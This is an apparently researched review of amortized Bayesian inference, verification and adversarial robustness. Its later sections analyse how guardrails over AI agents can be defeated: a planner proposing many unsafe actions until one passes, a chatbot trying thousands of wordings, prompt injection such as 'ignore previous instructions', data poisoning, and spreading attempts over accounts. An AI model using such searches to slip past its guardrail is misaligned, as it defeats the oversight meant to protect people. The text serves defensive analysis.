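Dax and colleagues found that DINGO's tails are occasionally too thin, so a small sample can miss regions of the posterior and underestimate both the evidence and the error in that estimate. They recommend checking whether the evidence estimate stabilizes as the number of draws grows. For GW200129 it did not, and the efficiency kept falling.

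For GW151012, a standard sampler gave a log evidence of −16,412.73 ± 0.09, and DINGO gave −16,412.88 ± 0.01. If the higher figure were exactly right, DINGO's draws would have missed about 14 per cent of the posterior. The researchers fitted a density to a million draws from the standard sampler, reweighted those, and got −16,412.89 ± 0.01. This makes a missed region unlikely, although they acknowledge that the second test was not fully independent. Few users would repeat this check for every event, because the million draws required 50 sampler runs of about a day each.

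Later studies apply the method to harder problems. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) uses it for signals that a massive object has distorted on their way to Earth, and notes that a lower efficiency requires more draws for the same effective sample size. Getting 10,000 effective draws takes 100,000 real ones at 10 per cent efficiency and 10 million at 0.1 per cent. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adds parameters for departures from general relativity. Its network draws 20 parameters at once, the program samples the phase separately, and importance sampling corrects the resulting 21-dimensional draws.

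### Refining the answer step by step

Another approach changes the distribution itself. *Semi-amortized variational inference* starts from the network's output, for example the mean and width of a Gaussian, and adjusts these numbers for the one dataset at hand. Write φ for the numbers and q_φ for the distribution they describe. Each step moves φ uphill on

E over θ ∼ q_φ of [ log p(x | θ) + log p(θ) − log q_φ(θ) ] = log p(x) − KL(q_φ ‖ posterior)

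Since log p(x) does not depend on φ, increasing this function reduces the divergence from the posterior. With enough steps, the result approaches the best nearby member of the family, which removes the amortization gap if that member is also the best overall. The approximation gap remains. In the image experiments of Cremer and colleagues, perfect refinement would have removed about 72 per cent of the error on colour photographs.

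Running MCMC from the network's draws can remove both errors, because the chains are not limited to a family of distributions. The network provides only the starting points, so a poor answer usually only lengthens the warm-up.

Neither method reliably finds a missed peak. In the two-peak example, refinement would shrink the network's Gaussian to the correct width around −5 and stop there, with 0.22 nats of error left. MCMC chains started from the network's draws would also all begin near −5. The posterior density midway between the peaks is less than 1/200,000 of its value at −5, so chains that move in small steps would almost never reach the other peak. Their results would be similar, so they would pass the usual convergence test, which is informative only if the chains start in different places. An analyst should therefore start some chains elsewhere, for instance from the prior.

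| Method | Error on familiar data | Wrong answer on strange data | Missed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Corrects it | Corrects it if the draws cover the posterior | Usually misses it |
| Semi-amortized refinement | Removes the amortization gap only | Corrects it if the steps lead to the right region | Usually misses it |
| MCMC from the network's draws | Corrects it | Corrects it after a longer warm-up | Usually misses it unless some chains start elsewhere |

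All three require a likelihood. For models that exist only as simulators, Kühmichel and colleagues describe running MCMC on a likelihood that a second network estimates, but that network may be unreliable on the same unusual data as the first.

### Averaging over proposed statements

When a query (x, y) arrives, the Scientist AI's Explainer proposes a few relevant statements, possibly with a structure such as a chain of causes. The program samples their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities, then asks the Predictor for the probability of y given x and those values. It repeats this M times and averages:

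Q_avg(y | x) = (1/M) Σ Q(y | x, zⱼ), with each zⱼ drawn from Q(z | x)

For the exact posterior, this average would converge to Pₙ(y | x) whichever statements the Explainer chose, because

Pₙ(y | x) = Σ over z of Pₙ(z | x) · Pₙ(y | x, z)

The choice matters only because the Predictor is imperfect. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, for which a good proof sketch may justify more confidence than a direct guess.

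The Explainer's average uses only the Predictor's own probabilities, whereas the weights in DINGO's importance sampling include a likelihood that physics code calculates without the network. Bengio and colleagues therefore call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

Averaging reduces errors that vary from one set of statements to another, but not errors that all the sets share. Suppose a new coolant raises the correct risk of an explosion to 5 per cent, but the Predictor has never learned that the coolant is explosive. Suppose also that each of its answers is 4 percentage points too low, plus a random error of about 0.5 points. Averaging 100 answers shrinks the random error to 0.05 points but doesn't reduce the 4-point error. The system would report 1 per cent with very little spread, so the spread wouldn't reveal the error, much as the importance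 weights didn't reveal the missed peak.

The step does have one advantage over a larger network, because the system can show people the proposed statements along with the answer. An engineer who knows about the coolant might notice that none of the statements mentions it, in which case the independent information comes from the engineer.

A program could also look for contradictions among the Predictor's answers. Suppose the Predictor assigns a gas release a probability of 8 per cent if a pump fails and 0.2 per cent if it does not. A pump failure then multiplies the odds of a release by about 43. Suppose it also assigns a pump failure a probability of 30 per cent if there was a release and 5 per cent if there was none. A release then multiplies the odds of a pump failure by about 8. These two odds ratios are equal in any joint distribution, so at least one of the four answers is wrong.

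Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies how hard it is to find such contradictions. If all the probabilities are positive, any clash between p(x | y) and p(y | x) shows up in some set of two values of x and two values of y, which is quick to check. But if x and y each consist of 100 yes-or-no variables, even a reduced search has about 10^60 sets to check. Emerson proves that deciding whether a clash exists is intractable in general, under standard assumptions about computation. A guardrail could therefore act on a contradiction it finds, but could not be expected to certify that a large Predictor has none.

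### Answers that come with a proof

For some questions, a separate program can check the answer without trusting the network. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes training *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then prove to a verification algorithm that the answer is correct. The proof may be a single message or an exchange in which the verifier sends follow-up questions. An earlier version, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), gives the definitions and experiments.

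The verifier must be *sound*. For every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover, however powerful,

P(verifier accepts y) ≤ s

where s is a small error probability that a human has proved from the verifier's code. This guarantee is *worst-case*, since it does not depend on how often a question appears in training. The model's ability to produce acceptable proofs is only an *average-case* property. If it succeeds on a share β of questions from some distribution, at least β − s of its answers there are correct. On unfamiliar questions it may succeed much less often, but the verifier will still reject nearly every wrong answer. A failure to generalize then leads to a missing answer instead of a false one.

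Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a suitable proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

(−1) · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. A wrong answer like 3 has no such pair, since every integer combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. Here s is zero.

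One study trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter transformer on numbers up to 10,000. *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate accepted proofs. *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* has the model generate its own proofs and reinforces those the verifier accepts. Annotated transcripts also include some intermediate steps of the calculation.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
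|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcript learning, the verifier would have rejected more than a third of all answers even though they were correct. Annotation nearly eliminated these rejections. The annotated models also proved some answers whose calculation needed more steps than any annotation had included, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

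Developers of large language models have since widely adopted training with verifier feedback. This training can improve a model's average performance, but a user gets the worst-case guarantee only by running a sound verifier on the answer itself.

Amit and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem showing that a verifier exists for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. The prover in that theorem is allowed unlimited computing power, though researchers have designed proofs that an efficient prover can produce for narrower classes of problem. Someone also has to write a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each task.

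*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that are trained networks. These could handle questions for which nobody can write a checking program, but they may also fail on arguments unlike those in their training. The paper also mentions another kind of certificate, a *proof of inference*, which shows that an output came from a particular model but not that the output is correct.

Other proofs concern a model's average behaviour. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check a developer's claim about accuracy or calibration with the developer's help. To distinguish a true claim from one that is off by g, the auditor has to evaluate only about 1/g outputs instead of 1/g², which is on the order of 100 instead of 10,000 when g is one percentage point. When inputs come from the real world, the auditor still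 has to collect about 10,000 of them. The result applies only to the distribution those inputs came from, and it cannot certify the answer to a single unusual query.

A verifier can check a Bayesian probability if the model is explicit. In a Bayesian network with known probability tables, a posterior is a ratio of two sums. The sums may have an enormous number of terms, but a computer can add them one at a time using little memory. The result therefore has an interactive proof in principle, though producing the proof might take as much work as the exact calculation that amortization was meant to avoid.

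The Scientist AI's posterior Pₙ is much harder to check. Bengio and colleagues point out that a claim such as "Pₙ(y | x) is below 1 per cent" is a definite mathematical statement, even when y concerns something nobody can observe. But checking it would require summing over all the causal models that the system's language can express, and they describe Pₙ as intractable in general. For example, there is no practical way to verify the claim that an untried chemical process has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

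Proofs could still establish parts of such an answer. When the Explainer proposes a mathematical statement or the output of a program, ordinary code could check it and replace the Predictor's estimate with the verified result. In the earlier pump example, a program can confirm the arithmetic that combines the probabilities, but not how often a pump failure leads to overheating.

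## Inputs built to make an inference network fail

A sound verifier rejects wrong answers no matter who picks the queries, but a network's average accuracy depends on how often each kind of query turns up, and whoever picks the queries controls that. If a guardrail misjudges one kind of query that makes up a millionth of normal traffic, ordinary users will rarely run into the error. Someone who wants a dangerous action approved can search for that kind of query and send nothing else, which raises the error rate on their queries to 100 per cent.

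### Search without an attacker

The same thing can happen when nobody intends harm. An AI agent planning a task might propose many actions, submit each one to a guardrail and carry out one that passes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one unsafe action in 10,000. If the planner makes 10,000 independent unsafe proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

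or about 63 per cent. With 50,000 proposals it is over 99 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent for 10,000 proposals, the guardrail could wrongly pass only about one unsafe action in a million.

The actions that pass are also a biased sample. Suppose only unsafe shortcuts would meet a deadline, and the planner proposes 10,000 of them. A guardrail that blocks 9,999 is 99.99 per cent accurate, but the only action it passes is unsafe.

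Selection also turns small errors into large ones. Suppose 10,000 actions each carry a 5 per cent risk, and the guardrail's estimates of the log odds have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The reported risk for a single action will usually be between 2 and 12 per cent. But the lowest of the 10,000 estimates will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations too low, giving a reported risk of about 0.1 per cent, and a planner that prefers the lowest reported risk will choose that action.

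In practice, a planner's proposals are rarely independent. If the planner keeps proposing variants of one kind of action, the guardrail may block them all, or it may misjudge the whole kind and pass them all. A planner that revises rejected proposals until the reported risk falls will probably find the guardrail's errors faster than one that proposes at random. Designers can limit the number of proposals or have a separately trained guardrail recheck the chosen action, though the recheck helps only if the two guardrails make different mistakes.

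### Small changes that move the posterior

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, carried out the founding study of deliberately chosen inputs for neural posterior estimation. They trained networks on 100,000 simulations from each of six models, including a nerve cell, a predator and its prey, an epidemic and a generator of handwritten digits. For 10,000 fresh datasets from each model, they looked for the small change δ that moved the network's posterior furthest, as measured by

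KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ), with the length of δ at most ε

The limit ε ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. It limits the size of the whole change, so each measurement may move very little. For the digits, the largest allowed change had a length of 0.5 across 784 pixels. Spread evenly, that is about 0.018 per pixel, well below the simulator's noise of 0.05.

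In every model, the chosen changes moved the posterior more than random noise of the same size did, and by several orders of magnitude in all but the simplest, a linear Gaussian model. In one example, a barely visible change to a voltage recording with a single spike gave a posterior whose simulations had two spikes. As the changes grew, the networks became overconfident about wrong parameter values, and their credible regions contained the true values much less often than they should have.

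Changing the data should change the correct posterior somewhat. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) explains that, under standard assumptions, the exact posterior depends continuously on the data. A sudden jump in the network's answer therefore suggests a fault in the network, although the exact posterior can also change steeply. Gloeckler and colleagues used MCMC to check how much the correct posterior moved for some of the models. For the digits, it hardly moved, while the network's answer changed greatly. For the epidemic, part of the shift was legitimate, because the correct posterior also moved substantially when altered datasets showed infections rising again after nearly reaching zero, which the simulator cannot produce. Even there, the network's answers often seemed arbitrary.

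Some of the vulnerable datasets came from parameter regions where training examples were plentiful, so giving a region more training weight does not by itself remove its vulnerabilities. A dataset of 784 numbers can change in so many directions that even dense training leaves most small changes untried.

More simulations helped in the linear Gaussian model, where the researchers could calculate how far an input change of a given size can move the exact posterior. Such changes could move the posteriors from networks trained on 1,000 simulations well past this limit, while most networks trained on 100,000 came close to it. This partly supports the view that enough training makes networks robust, but networks for the harder models were still vulnerable after 100,000 simulations.

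An average of ten networks was about as vulnerable as a single network when the researchers chose the changes to fool the average itself, even though the most damaging changes differed between networks. Adding random noise to the training data also did little to reduce the vulnerability.

### A penalty on sensitivity

Gloeckler and colleagues proposed a defence that makes the network's answer vary more smoothly with the data. For a small change δ,

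KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ) ≈ ½ · δᵀ I δ

I = E over θ ∼ q of [ ∇ log q(θ | x) · ∇ log q(θ | x)ᵀ ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the data, and the matrix I is the *Fisher information*. Its largest eigenvalue shows how far the most damaging small change can move the answer. That eigenvalue is expensive to compute, so the method penalizes the trace of I, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is at least as large:

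loss = −log q(θ | x) + β · trace(I)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier example of one noisy measurement x of a Gaussian quantity, where the correct posterior has mean x/2 and variance 1/2, shows the cost. Among Gaussian answers whose mean is proportional to x and whose variance is fixed, the penalized loss is lowest at

mean = x/(2 + 2β), variance = 1 − 1/(2 + 2β)

With β = 1, a measurement of 3 gives a mean of 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the variance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Fisher information falls from 0.5 to 0.083, so a small change in the data moves the answer about a sixth as far in KL divergence. As β grows, the answer approaches the prior and depends less on the data. More training cannot remove this bias, because the penalty has changed the optimum.

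In the experiments, a moderate penalty greatly improved robustness and reduced average accuracy only slightly. Over a range of β, accuracy was nearly constant while robustness varied widely, so networks with almost the same loss can respond very differently to a chosen input. The defence also worked on a model of three neurons in a crab's stomach, with 31 parameters and 750,000 training simulations. When the recordings were altered, simulations from the network's posterior still matched them only if the penalty was used. With the penalty, the posteriors were underconfident even after large changes.

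Estimates that stay too close to the prior can be dangerous in a guardrail, even though scientists often prefer underconfidence to overconfidence. Suppose 0.1 per cent of all actions cause harm, and the evidence about one action raises its risk to 5 per cent. A network that underreacts to evidence would report a risk closer to 0.1 per cent.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst dataset within a small distance of each training example. A related method, TRADES, penalizes the divergence between the network's answers to the original and altered data. Both gave about as much protection as the Fisher penalty, but they require a search for a damaging change to every example on every pass through the data. With one common type of network and 100,000 simulations, training averaged 60 seconds without a defence, 250 with the Fisher penalty, 770 with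 adversarial training and 2,790 with TRADES.

Adversarial training also changes the answer that the network learns. As Gloeckler and colleagues show, the network approaches the posterior of a model in which someone has altered the data x into x̃:

p̃(θ | x̃) ∝ p(θ) · ∫ p(x̃ | x, θ) p(x | θ) dx

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes the adversary in the model. Its proactive defence gives each training input a hidden altered version and averages over the possible alterations. Most of the computation happens before deployment, so predictions are as fast as they would be without the defence. The designers have to specify what an adversary can do, and an attack of another kind may still succeed.

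In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) train networks to minimize the worst loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the simulated one. Their networks were better calibrated and less overconfident when simulations were scarce. This helps against overfitting, which is a different problem from an input chosen to fool a trained network.

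### Extra computation on suspicious inputs

Other defences leave the trained network unchanged. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) adjust the summary numbers that the network receives. For each observed dataset, their method looks for the summary whose predicted data are closest to the observations, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. A single corrupted measurement among 100 can change this distance only slightly, however extreme it is. They prove robustness guarantees and report large gains over existing robust methods with little extra computation.

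If a likelihood is available, importance sampling can expose an altered input, as it did with the false gravitational-wave data that Dax and colleagues constructed. An attacker who knows about the check can search for inputs that both fool the network and pass the check, so a check works best when it relies on something other than the network. A detection score computed from the network's own summaries may share the network's weaknesses.

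A guardrail could use more computation on queries that resemble many recently rejected ones, for example by comparing its answers to several paraphrases. This would catch an error that depends on one particular wording, but not an error about the action itself, because every paraphrase would get the same wrong answer.

### Tests on tables and Bayesian neural networks

An attacker can target a prior-fitted network through the row to predict or the labelled rows in its context. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, under eight manipulations of 49 classification datasets. TabPFN's average score fell from 0.854 on clean data to 0.756 under the most damaging manipulation, and XGBoost's fell from 0.828 to 0.737. TabPFN scored higher in every condition, but its lead narrowed under five of the eight manipulations,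 so it was not consistently more robust. These averages don't measure how wrong the network might be on the worst single row.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's performance stayed high when the data included irrelevant features and mislabelled examples. This is useful evidence about how it handles messy data. It is weak evidence about inputs chosen to cause failure, because random noise did much less damage than such inputs in the 2023 study. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies attacks at prediction time and defences that work through the context. It also describes APT, a prior-fitted transformer pretrained on adversarially generated synthetic data instead of data from a fixed distribution.

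Researchers have also studied whether Bayesian inference itself protects against such inputs, using Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over a posterior on the network's weights. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020) reported excellent robustness with full MCMC, but only a marginal gain over standard training when a single network was trained to imitate the MCMC predictions. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gave theoretical reasons for robustness, but its guarantee holds only for infinitely large networks.

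Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) dispute these hopes in *Attacking Bayes*. They found that even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient form of MCMC, were highly susceptible to fairly simple attacks. Attacks also defeated methods that used the networks' uncertainty to detect altered inputs. They identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that claimed the networks were inherently robust. Reducing the amortization gap would therefore not be enough to protect an inference network if the posterior it approximates is itself vulnerable to attack.

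### Chosen queries and the Scientist AI

The guarantees in the 2026 Predictor paper do not cover adversarial queries or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system processes. They also do not cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, which would include a planner that searches for actions its guardrail will pass.

This exclusion matters for the argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In the paper's chatbot example, all 10,000 harmful replies had to pass the guardrail, each with a 1 per cent chance. Suppose the chatbot can instead try up to 2,000 wordings of each reply, with independent errors. The chance that every wording of a given reply fails is 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion, so the chance of getting some harmful version of all 10,000 replies past the guardrail is above 99.99 per cent. Errors on different wordings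 of the same reply would not be independent, but the example shows that a search can produce coordinated errors that would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless expect the design to give partial robustness, because it represents untrusted text as a statement that somebody made. If a document contains "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives those words as a fact about the document rather than as an instruction. This separation addresses a weakness of current language models, which receive instructions and data in the same form.

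The same representation should limit *data poisoning*, the planting of false records in the training data, because a planted claim's truth is only one possible explanation for why it was made. Suppose 20 websites say that a toxic compound is safe, and each statement is twice as likely if the compound really is safe. Treating the statements as independent would multiply the odds of safety by about a million. If one company wrote all 20, they should count roughly as one statement and only double the odds. The records include each claim's source, place and date, which could help the Predictor detect the common origin, but a careful attacker would try to hide it.

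Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these protections do not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution or the program that converts text into attributed records. They state requirements for that program but do not supply one. The protections also do little against a query that contains only an accurate description, with no instructions or false claims, if the network happens to misjudge it.

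The Predictor does not store earlier queries, so it would treat the ten-thousandth variant of a rejected request like the first. The surrounding code can include a history of past queries in the context for each harm estimate, and designers could use that history to tighten the threshold after repeated rejections. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts.
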